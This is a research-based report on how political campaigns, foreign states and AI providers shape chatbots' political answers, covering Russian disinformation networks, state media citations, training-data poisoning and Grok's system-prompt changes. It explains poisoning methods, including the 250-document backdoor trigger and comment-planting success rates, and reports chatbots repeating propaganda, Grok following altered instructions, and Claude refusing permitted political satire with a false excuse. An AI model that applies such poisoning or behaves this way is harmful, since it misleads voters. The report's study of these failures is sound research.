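Campaigns also have to compete with other people's websites. Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm, reported in February 2026 that far-right sites and sites with "very low" factual accuracy had made themselves easier for AI tools to read than center-left or highly factual outlets had. When a news organization blocks AI companies to protect its business, AI tools may draw more on sites that allow access.

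Being easy to read helps a site only at the second step, when the assistant opens pages. In Miyazaki and Thompson's study, GPT relied most on the Associated Press, Claude on Yahoo, Gemini on PBS and Grok on The New York Times. None of these is a fringe site. But Senate races get more coverage than almost any others. In a legislative district where the only local newspaper has a paywall, a partisan site could be the only recent account that an assistant can open. Dewey's finding is more worrying for that kind of race, though it measures access, not how often assistants cite such sites. The firm also advises clients on making their websites more accessible to AI, so it benefits when they worry about falling behind.

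Reddit comes up repeatedly in both the sales pitches and the complaints. In a case study that Run for Something gave to NOTUS, chatbots ranked the billionaire Tom Steyer sixth among candidates for governor of California on working-class affordability, and also on the cost of living and education funding. They often cited threads from Reddit's California forum alongside reports from newsrooms such as CalMatters. Steyer had spent more than $200 million of his own money and finished third in the primary. The case study partly blames the chatbots for the result, but they may have reflected what many Californians already thought of him. It does show that an assistant can cite anonymous comments alongside professional reporting. A campaign could exploit this by posting under ordinary-looking names, and readers would find it very hard to tell.

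### How good the evidence is that this works

Chatbots can change their answers without anyone editing a website. The Center for Campaign Innovation, which studies campaign methods, examined 3,816 chatbot answers about 161 candidates for Congress. When its researchers repeated a question to the same chatbot, EconoTimes reports, the answer's favorability rating matched only 66 percent of the time and otherwise moved by at least one point. With that much variation, a single changed answer is weak evidence that Lloyd's new page caused the change, though the page probably does explain why the chatbot began to mention details that had not been online before.

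The same study gives mixed evidence for GEO. Campaign websites appeared in 55 percent of the answers, so candidates can get their own words in front of an assistant. But answers that cited a candidate's site were no more favorable to that candidate than other answers. Those answers could still have used the campaign's preferred framing, which a favorability score might miss. The study also compared existing answers, so it can't rule out that candidates with bad press rely more on their own websites, which would hide a real benefit.

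Much of the evidence that the method works comes from people with something to sell. Lloyd's case and the Steyer study both involve CampSight. A Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned the study that praised Ossoff's pages, and an AI marketing platform carried it out. Caucus AI, a company founded by two analysts from Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, tracks chatbots' answers about candidates and found that new text on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes. That is a useful measure of speed, but it doesn't show how long Wikipedia's editors would leave the text in place. Operatives told NOTUS that campaigns find Wikipedia harder to edit than other sites.

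Commercial research suggests that a chatbot's recommendation can lead people to look up what it recommends, which gives campaigns a reason to seek one. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) matched people's chatbot conversations to their later web browsing. Among users who had shown no recent interest in a brand, 7.2 percent searched for it on Google in the week after a chatbot recommended it, compared with 2.9 percent in similar earlier weeks. The share searching for brands of the same type that the chatbot had not named rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, an AI visibility company, and they did not assign recommendations at random, so some users' interest in the brand may already have been growing. They also did not test whether editing web pages can produce a recommendation, and people who search for a candidate may not vote for that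 candidate.

Germain's test and SIREN had the least commercial interest behind them, and neither involved a candidate. Together with the campaign cases, they make it likely that a well-written page can fill a gap in an assistant's knowledge, and plausible that it can change a ranking when the assistant reads it. They provide little evidence on whether a campaign can hold an advantage in a well-covered race when its opponent does the same. Beth Simone Noveck, a professor at Northeastern University who studies democracy and AI, told The New York Times that the models' unpredictability makes the process very hard to control, even for people who master some of the techniques.

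Haines told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. He told Reuters that he had seen a Reddit comment turn up in an AI answer the next day, but that his worst fears had not come true in 2026 because the models had become fairly good at distinguishing trustworthy information. Both statements could be true if candidates exert that control mostly by supplying accurate facts that were missing.

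Researchers could easily run a better test. They could take a few hundred candidates in small races, improve the web pages of a random half, and ask several assistants the same questions many times before and after the change. Choosing the half at random would separate the effect of the pages from the effects of news events and model updates, and repeating the questions would average out variation between answers.

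### Where campaigning becomes propaganda

Publishing a clear policy page is part of a candidate's job. Voters have always complained about vague platforms, and a page that states a position, gives details and answers common questions is as useful to a person as to a machine. Thomas Howell, Visigent's chief executive, argues that if a campaign doesn't publish the right information, nobody knows what the AI will use instead. The omissions in Mississippi and Denver support this argument, since missing information left voters with worse answers. CampSight's Run for Something Action goes further, saying "It's not advertising" in its sales material and describing the work as a way of meeting voters where they are.

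That claim is harder to accept. The same page promises to help campaigns "control" their AI narrative and to get candidates described favorably, which is what advertising is for. A voter who reads a campaign's website knows that it is one-sided and can discount it. When an assistant repeats the website's claims in its own comparison, the voter, who may have gone to the assistant to avoid campaign material, loses that warning. Caville and colleagues make the same point about hotels, where a claim from one page by an interested party can look like the model's own judgment.

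A reasonable line between acceptable and unacceptable material would depend on what a campaign places and where, since outsiders can't see its intentions. Lloyd's page is clearly acceptable because it carries his name, describes his actual positions, and isn't presented as anyone else's opinion. American Bridge's research is one-sided but can also be acceptable if it is accurate and the group's name stays on it. A false claim would be unacceptable even on a candidate's own website, because an assistant may repeat it to people who never see who made it.

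Visigent's proposal is a harder case because it combines pages on the campaign's own site with paid placements on other people's. A campaign would pay for space on a site that assistants already cite to borrow that site's reputation. An assistant could treat ten such placements as ten independent sources that agree, when one campaign paid for all of them. The agreement would be fake even if every sentence were true. The same applies to Reddit threads that campaign staff write while posing as ordinary residents.

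Labels would help only if assistants included them in their answers. An assistant can easily write "according to the candidate's website," and because GPT often cites such sites, this would make a real difference. An unlabeled placement or an anonymous post gives the assistant no sponsor to name, so the campaign that paid for it would have to disclose that on the page.

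## State propaganda in assistants' answers

Governments pay for the same kind of work as political campaigns do, on a larger scale. Israel's government has a $46.5 million contract with Clock Tower X, the firm of Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 reelection campaign. Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* describes hundreds of blog posts that Parscale's operation has published for Israel. One asserts that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organizations, and another casts doubt on the Israeli military's killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl, in 2024.

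The sites appear to be meant for AI assistants rather than human readers. Most draw only a few hundred visitors a month, and Parscale's initial agreement promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations." The wording is public because US law requires agents of foreign governments to disclose their contracts.

The agreement is good evidence of what Israel wanted, but the evidence that the effort worked is weaker. Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" in getting AI systems to use its sites, but declined to provide data. Disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's analysis of chatbot queries and training data also concluded that the effort was working, and their opinion is better evidence than a contractor's. But a site's presence in training data or among an answer's sources shows only that the model had access to it, and the answer might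 have been the same without it. A controlled test like that of Caville and colleagues could check this by asking a model about journalists in Gaza with Clock Tower X's pages among the search results, and then without them.

### A fake video and three AI tools

Russia's operations have no public contract, so researchers have to infer who is behind them. The fake video about James Talarico appeared on October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. In it, a man claims to be a former student of Talarico's and uses a real person's name. That person says he is not the man in the video, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes similar treatment of a second Democratic Senate candidate.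 The attribution to Storm-1516 fits the group's record, which includes spreading a similar false accusation against Minnesota Governor Tim Walz in the previous election cycle.

NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, checked AI tools' answers the next morning, when the video had been online for almost 24 hours. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false accusation. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms.

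A day is too short for a provider to train a model on a new story, so the tools almost certainly found it through live search. Before Lead Stories published its fact check on October 21, a search on the accusation would mainly have returned pages repeating it. A breaking story can therefore create a data void even around a well-known candidate. The void closes once reporters have covered the accusation, but Texans were already voting. It is unknown how many of them asked an assistant about Talarico during those hours.

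### The Pravda network

It is still unclear whether Storm-1516 meant to reach chatbots. Since early 2025, researchers have also argued about whether the Pravda network, a large set of pro-Russian websites, was meant to reach them. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers filter the network out of its training data, reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. By 2026 the network had grown to nearly 300 sites, according to Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes*.

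NewsGuard and another US organization, the American Sunlight Project, argued that the network's intended audience was language models and that Russia was "grooming" them by flooding the web with text they would absorb in training or find in searches. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. One of the questions was whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, a scene that Storm-1516 had staged. Four of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact and cited Pravda articles, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet.

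A month later, a team from Manchester and Bern put that question and 12 others to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8 percent, cited a Pravda site, but only four of them used the link to support the claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation campaign, but about a third of them treated the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports."

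The researchers reasoned that the two theories predict different patterns. If Russia had groomed the models, Pravda links should appear in answers to all kinds of questions. If data voids are the cause, the links should appear only where the assistant has little else to cite. The 13 questions covered both situations:

| Questions | Example | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
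| Three on widely debunked claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 |
| Five matched to obscure Pravda stories | Did a Russian missile kill NATO generals in Sumy? | 160 | 20 |

The data-void theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is limited because most of the citations came from one assistant. Copilot cited Pravda in none of its 24 answers about the three well-known claims and in 28 of its 80 answers to the other questions. Grok cited it only six times, and ChatGPT and Gemini never did.

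Citations also can't reveal all the possible effects of grooming, because a model could repeat a claim from its training data without giving a link. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited Pravda. Those answers might have come from its training data, or Gemini might have accepted the questions' premises. Alyukov and colleagues think data voids are the more likely cause, partly because several chatbots gave the same wrong answers, but they acknowledge they did not test the alternatives.

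Some of the gap between NewsGuard's 33 percent and their 5 percent comes from method. They criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, not publishing the full list of prompts, and grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own wording may have lowered their figure, because every question asked for a "yes" or "no" before the explanation, which could make a model more careful about its verdict.

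### Motive, mechanism and a better test

The two sides are partly answering different questions, since the grooming claim is about what Russia intends and the data void explanation is about why an assistant repeats a story. Russia could be trying to influence models everywhere and succeeding only where nobody else has written about the subject.

Leaked documents described in The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* offer some evidence of intent. They include a plan to "create an alternative information ecosystem" and to affect what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine. However, Alyukov and colleagues point out that the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. If the operators wanted to exploit data voids, they would presumably concentrate on obscure topics. But bulk translation is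 also a cheap way to fill data voids without having to find them first.

The two sides disagree less about the mechanism than the dispute suggests. NewsGuard's own co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, argues in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* that misinformation sites are often the only news that AI models can access. In one of NewsGuard's 2026 examples, Claude repeated a false report, amplified by 11 Pravda sites, that 450 Ukrainians die every month trying to cross one river into Hungary to avoid the draft. This fits Crovitz's argument well, since few reliable outlets would have had a reason to write about that number before someone invented it.

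A better test would use the same false claims and change one thing at a time. Researchers would first ask a model about each claim with web search turned off. If it affirmed the claim, and an older model trained before the claim existed did not, training would be the likely cause. They would then turn search on, with and without the Pravda network's pages, and then add one reliable rebuttal to the results that include those pages. The rebuttal should correct the answer if the problem is a data void, but make little difference if the number of Pravda pages sways the model.

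The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used questions about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. In a small trial with Claude Sonnet 5, the researchers blocked 191 sites from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for only one with it. Yet Claude's answers agreed with the claims about as often either way, 10 times under one condition and 13 under the other. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, but the result is plausible because blocking bad pages doesn't supply good ones, and Claude's searches may have returned the same claims from sites that weren't on the list.

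According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data.

### One sanctioned outlet in five models

*GEO for Geopolitics*, a 2026 study by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, examined the presence of a single Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, in AI assistants' answers. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it.

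The researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote prompts about them in English, French and German. One narrative alleged that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral gave 3,000 answers, or an average of four for each narrative in each language from each model. Nilsson-Julien, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports the results:

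- In 16.6 percent of answers, the model served the operation's purposes, either by endorsing a narrative or by repeating it uncritically as a legitimate part of the debate.
- In 30.9 percent, it discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions.
- In about 52 percent, it rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

The first two figures add up to almost half of the answers, but not all of those answers necessarily spread propaganda, because an answer can leave out the sanctions without endorsing the story. Among the worst answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence for the claim about human meat, and Mistral Small 3.2 backed a story that linked Ukraine's power shortages to cryptocurrency mining by President Zelenskyy's circle.

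OpenAI objected that the researchers had tested a model it has since retired, which was available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from Vibe Work, a finished product with built-in reasoning and context scanning. Google and xAI did not respond before Nilsson-Julien's article appeared. The objections are reasonable but limited. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, calls all five models "frontier", but GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 are small and inexpensive. Their answers are a poor guide to ChatGPT's current answers, though they matter to anyone who builds a product on a cheap model. GDI also found similar failures in Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large a few months later, so the problem is not limited to old models.

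Demos also argues that the foundation's operators built their pages for machines. According to Miller, 98 percent of the audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile critique on the security blog flyingpenguin, points out that a standard WordPress plugin adds this kind of setting automatically, and that it appears on Demos's own website and on Euronews. Researchers therefore can't use the setting to tell a propaganda operation from an ordinary blog. Miller's stronger point is that the models cited the foundation's material through 437 different addresses across a group of connected sites, which made one source look like many. Spreading the same material that widely takes deliberate work, although sympathizers could do some of it without instructions.

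flyingpenguin also complains that the researchers never checked whether the models had found the claims in a search or remembered them from training. The links suggest searching, at least in the answers that included them. But a model can sometimes reproduce an address that it has memorized, and asking the same questions with search turned off would have settled the matter.

### Citing a state outlet and repeating a falsehood

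A much higher figure, 57 percent, comes from *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. In October and November 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on the conflicts over Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. Every question ended with "Cite your sources." They counted an answer if it cited any outlet that FDD's experts considered state-aligned, even if every statement in the answer was true. A state-aligned outlet was one that promotes a government's agenda and lacks editorial independence.

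The result depends heavily on classifying Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government mostly funds, as state-aligned. Al Jazeera appeared 52 percent of the time. If FDD calculated both percentages on the same base, only about 5 percent of answers cited another state-aligned outlet without also citing Al Jazeera. A reader who considers Al Jazeera a news organization with a slant would get a very different number. The list of state-aligned sources also includes China's foreign ministry and several Chinese embassies. One of the questions asked for China's position on the war in Ukraine, and the ministry is the obvious source for that.

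The answers that cite state media are often not the ones that repeat falsehoods. An assistant can cite the Russian news agency TASS for what Moscow claims and add that nobody has confirmed it. It can also repeat a false story and cite respectable pages that never mention it, as Google's AI Overview did with Talarico. FDD found that answers were often more balanced than the articles they linked to, and worries that users who click through to check a fact will find more extreme material. Still, in the test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a false narrative than in those where it succeeded.

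FDD's findings on Russian outlets don't depend on how one classifies Al Jazeera. Pravda and TASS appeared in the citations for 20 percent of the neutral questions about Ukraine. When the researchers asked for the latest casualty figures, Claude cited Pravda, which did not appear in the first 100 results of an ordinary Google search for the same question. The data-void theory doesn't easily explain this, because journalists have covered the war's casualties extensively. Blocking may explain it, since FDD cites a study in which 71 percent of major news sites kept AI systems from retrieving their articles. But the Google comparison covers only a few striking examples. Across 30 questions, NPR found that AI answers and search engines linked to state media at largely similar rates.

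FDD also repeated some of its questions through developer interfaces, where the models cited Pravda about a fifth as often as in the consumer apps. This weakens the companies' objection to the Demos study, because the apps did worse, at least in citing state media.

Some users ask for state media directly. Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions, and three provided full summaries with links and quotes. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that they sometimes did so after opening pages that mentioned the sanctions. That may be a compliance problem for the providers, but users who ask for RT's news already know its source.

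### How each study chose its questions

The wording of a question can considerably change how often chatbots cite Russian state sources. In tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), chatbots cited Kremlin-attributed sources for just over 10 percent of neutral queries, but for almost a quarter of those designed to elicit pro-Russian views, according to Mediaconnect's *When Chatbots Surface Russian State Media*. Language mattered much less, as ISD found Russian sources in 12 of 60 results in Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 in German and French.

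The choice of claims matters at least as much, and so does the definition of a failure:

| Study | Where the questions came from | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | Answers that repeated the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Ten narrow claims and three well-known ones | Answers that supported the claim | 5% |
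| FDD | General questions about three conflicts, neutral and slanted | Answers that cited a state-aligned outlet | 57% |
| Miller and colleagues | 50 narratives from one sanctioned outlet | Answers that served the operation | 16.6% |
| NPR | 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, with neutral and leading questions | Answers that failed to debunk the claim clearly | About 25% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Answers that repeated the claim, even with a warning | About 70% |

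GDI's 70 percent is the most alarming figure in the table, but it includes answers that repeated a claim without presenting it as true. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 percent and Mistral in 48 percent, or about 20 percent and 34 percent of all their answers about contested or false claims. Answers about the same claim also varied a lot. The researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Some answers stated the capture as fact, some attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry, with or without a caution, and at least one reported no evidence for it.

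NPR's test has the advantage of comparing chatbots with ordinary search. The chatbots were less likely than the first page of search results to leave a false narrative completely unchallenged, but the AI summaries above those results did worse than the links. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the narratives most of the time. People may therefore see less state propaganda if they switch from a search engine to a chatbot, but more if they read only the AI summary.

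None of these studies used a representative sample of what people ask. FDD's neutral questions, such as "What happened in Ukraine today?", probably come closest, but FDD measured citations rather than accuracy. Google complained that the queries in NPR's test were "rare" and not typical. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check because only the providers know what their users ask. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would let researchers weight each kind of failure by how often users run into it.

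## Steering the model itself through training data and provider instructions

Text in a model's training data can affect every conversation, and so can a new instruction from the provider. By comparison, a planted memory affects one user, and a planted web page affects only the answers that draw on it. An outsider who wants to influence training has to publish something and wait for a model to be trained on it, but the provider can rewrite its instructions overnight.

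### From a web comment to a trained model

Much of the text that models learn from comes from crawls, which are automated copies of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment under someone else's article would end up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use. To avoid spamming real sites, they put their own comments into saved copies of the pages. About 72 percent of these comments survived the conversion to plain text, and filters for format, language and quality then let 5.5 percent through. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore:

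0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about one in 750

The estimate is based on one openly published set of filters, and spam protection on real sites would lower it. Advertisements did not work because they load separately, so the crawler's copy omits their text.

Even one in 750 could be enough if a model needs to see only a few planted documents. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many it takes (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

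Models of every size trained on 250 of these documents wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to work. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very difficult to poison. At Graf and colleagues' rate, an attacker would have to try to post comments on about 190,000 pages to get 250 into a training set, which is feasible with automated software.

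Making a model produce nonsense after a secret phrase sabotages it but has little use as propaganda. Voters also won't type the phrase. A candidate's name might serve as a trigger, but Souly and colleagues did not test one. A name also appears in much honest text, which would compete with the planted documents. In a second experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

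### Whether a preference can be planted the same way

Graf and colleagues came closer to testing opinions. They planted comments favoring one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. Then they measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favored company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the results in percent for their largest model (1.3 billion parameters).

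| Planted share of training text | Preferred the favored company, before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.001% | 63.7 | 53.6 |
| 0.01% | 71.2 | 54.6 |
| 0.1% | 71.5 | 54.0 |

The planted preference was clear before post-training, which removed most of it even though none of the post-training material was meant to correct it. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. The comments in these tests were laid out like a chat between a user and an assistant, a format that a filter could easily catch. When the comments read like ordinary prose, the effect in the largest model disappeared after post-training.

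The smallest dose in the table is roughly 520,000 tokens, or word fragments, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 long documents. Because comments are short, it would take about 10,000 of them to supply that much text, and attempts on nearly 8 million pages to get them into the training set. The resulting shift would be about two percentage points. Commercial assistants run on much larger models with more elaborate post-training, so the effect on them would be even smaller if the trend continues, but nobody has published such a test with political opinions.

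Triggers may be more durable than preferences. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites two studies, including one by Souly and colleagues, as evidence that planted behavior can survive later training. This may be because post-training changes how a model answers ordinary questions but never includes the rare phrase that acts as the trigger.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Graf and colleagues also warn that small languages are more exposed, since the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the available text. A campaign in a small language might therefore have more effect for the same money than these English figures suggest.

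### What a provider can change

A provider can steer a model through post-training, without planting anything in crawled web data. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes how this stage turns a raw model into an assistant. The provider first trains the model on questions paired with good answers. A few thousand pairs can be enough for it to answer questions on subjects the examples never covered. Human raters then rank several answers to the same question, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they ranked highest. The provider writes the raters' rules, which must settle which political questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. A small change to those rules could therefore affect the model's answers on many topics.

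The provider can also choose the model's training data. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, publicly invited X users to post "divisive facts" for training xAI's assistant, Grok. Musk described these as politically incorrect but factually true.

A change to the system prompt requires no training, so it takes effect at once and is just as easy to undo.

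### Grok in 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim, when X users asked it about other subjects. One exchange was about the streaming service Max, according to Cheddar. xAI said an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its policies but did not name the person responsible. PolitiFact reports that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, after users discovered that someone had manipulated Grok so that it wouldn't name Musk when asked who spreads misinformation.

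xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team to watch for problems around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The May instruction was easy to notice because it affected unrelated conversations. If it had applied only to questions about South Africa, users might have taken the answers for Grok's ordinary view.

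xAI made other changes officially, telling Grok over the July 4 weekend to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The New York Times measured the effect by testing Grok on 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts that xAI had used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes one of the questions, on whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to choose under the May prompt, but under the July 6 prompt it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

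By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to the Times passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers. The two comparisons are strong evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant. They also show that a system prompt is an imprecise way to shift answers across many questions, though it can precisely change the answer to a single one. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning," and the answer changed to low fertility rates, WBUR (2025) reports.

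xAI lost control of the tool that same month. An update on the night of July 7 brought back old instructions, and for 16 hours Grok followed them, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler." The company found the responsible lines through experiments with the wording. One of them told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. The programmer Simon Willison looked for that line in the history of xAI's published prompts and couldn't find it. Publishing prompts helps outsiders only if the published version is the one in use.

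### Later changes that nobody has explained

Timoneda ran the same scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 rarely took a position, but when it did, it moved toward the user's views, whether the user was liberal or conservative. Grok 4.3 still moved toward conservative users' views but gave liberal users answers near the middle of the scale. With refusals counted as neutral, the two versions' averages were almost the same, 5.10 and 4.72 out of 10, so an average alone would have hidden the change. The newer behavior fits Musk's public statements, but Timoneda notes that it could also be a side effect of other training decisions.

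A government can also be a provider. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on September 29, 2026, and it soon contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Within two days it had stopped answering some political questions, including ones about past elections, though it continued to debunk other claims by Trump, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The timing led to speculation that the administration had interfered, but a contractor might have made the same change out of nervousness.

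### Shaping answers by omission

A model can favor a government by refusing requests, even if it says nothing false. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions and that Meta funds through a trust, tested ten models from six companies. It asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. The requests came from Australia, where such flyers are legal. Five of the ten places, including China and Saudi Arabia, enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 34 percent of requests about those five and 14 percent of requests about the others.

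Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59 percent of requests about the restrictive places and 16 percent of the rest, while GPT-5.2 refused 24 and 23 percent. Grok 4 Fast refused none. Claude wrote a flyer against Trump every time but never wrote one against Xi Jinping. In one refusal, it said it couldn't criticize Xi "or any other political leader," which was plainly wrong, given the Trump flyers. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable.

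These results don't establish that companies set out to protect foreign rulers. Taiwan allows criticism of its leaders, yet Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, compared with an average of 47.5 percent for the other four permissive places. A policy of obeying local speech laws would not produce that gap. Claude may have learned to associate Taiwan with dangerous disputes, or with China. When the models did answer, they were also less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments, which a censor would dislike.

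DeepSeek-V3 was favorable in all 60 opinions it gave on China's leaders and institutions, and DeepSeek-R1 in 84 percent of its 56. R1 was favorable to Turkey's leaders and institutions only 2 percent of the time, so general caution about authoritarian governments can't explain the pattern. The Board ran both models on Google's servers, with its own neutral system prompt and Google's optional safety filters turned off. The preference must therefore come mainly from training rather than from the instructions in DeepSeek's own app.

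Chinese chatbots also decline political questions. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* cites an unnamed study in which they dodged about 36 percent of political queries, while ChatGPT dodged none. DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square or the Xinjiang camps. Yet the DeepSeek models in the Board's test almost never declined to give a political opinion, so a study that counted only refusals would have missed their praise for China. Western products can have similar gaps. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 percent in English. Governments can press providers for such refusals, but a refusal rate can't show whether one did.

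### How the channels compare

The table treats the provider's two main tools separately because they leave different evidence.

| | Text planted in training data | Changed system prompt | Changed post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for a trigger, probably high for an opinion | Almost nothing | Another round of training |
| Delay | Until a developer collects the text and trains a new model | Hours | Until the next release |
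| Precision | Poor, since outsiders don't control selection or later training | High for one question, uneven across many | Potentially high, but side effects are likely |
| Reach | Any model trained on the same pages, from any company | Users of one product | Every product built on the model |
| Chance of exposure | The text is public, but its effect is hard to prove | Sudden changes, leaks and published prompts can reveal it | Low unless someone has tested earlier versions |

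For a campaign or a foreign state, publishing pages for live search is more promising than trying to influence training. The Talarico video reached three AI tools within a day, and a new page can be aimed at a single race. Planting text for training makes more sense for an operation like the Pravda network, which publishes millions of articles anyway and can wait. Researchers have since tested how a steered chatbot affects users' opinions in an eight-week field experiment.

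### Telling a choice from an accident

A model can acquire a political slant that nobody chose, whether from an uneven supply of training text, from raters' own opinions, or from training that rewards agreeing with the user. Researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether a slant arose in one of these ways or was ordered. Reading the system prompt isn't enough either. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a Grok 4 system prompt that calls for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on loaded political questions, but that phrase could describe almost any assistant.

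Researchers can test where a slant comes from. If it disappears when they remove one instruction, as in the Times' comparison, that instruction produced it. If it remains under a neutral prompt, as with DeepSeek, it comes from training. With an open model, researchers could also compare the versions from before and after post-training. A slant already present in the earlier version probably came from the pretraining data, while one that appeared only in the later version came from the developer's examples and rules.

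Even then, the developer may not have intended the result. A slant is more suspicious when it serves little besides the provider's own interests, as with Grok's silence about Musk or R1's different treatment of China and Turkey. Timing can be further evidence of intent, especially if an owner has publicly promised the change. Proof would usually have to come from inside the company, such as dated prompts, raters' guidelines, records of who approved each edit, or testimony from employees.

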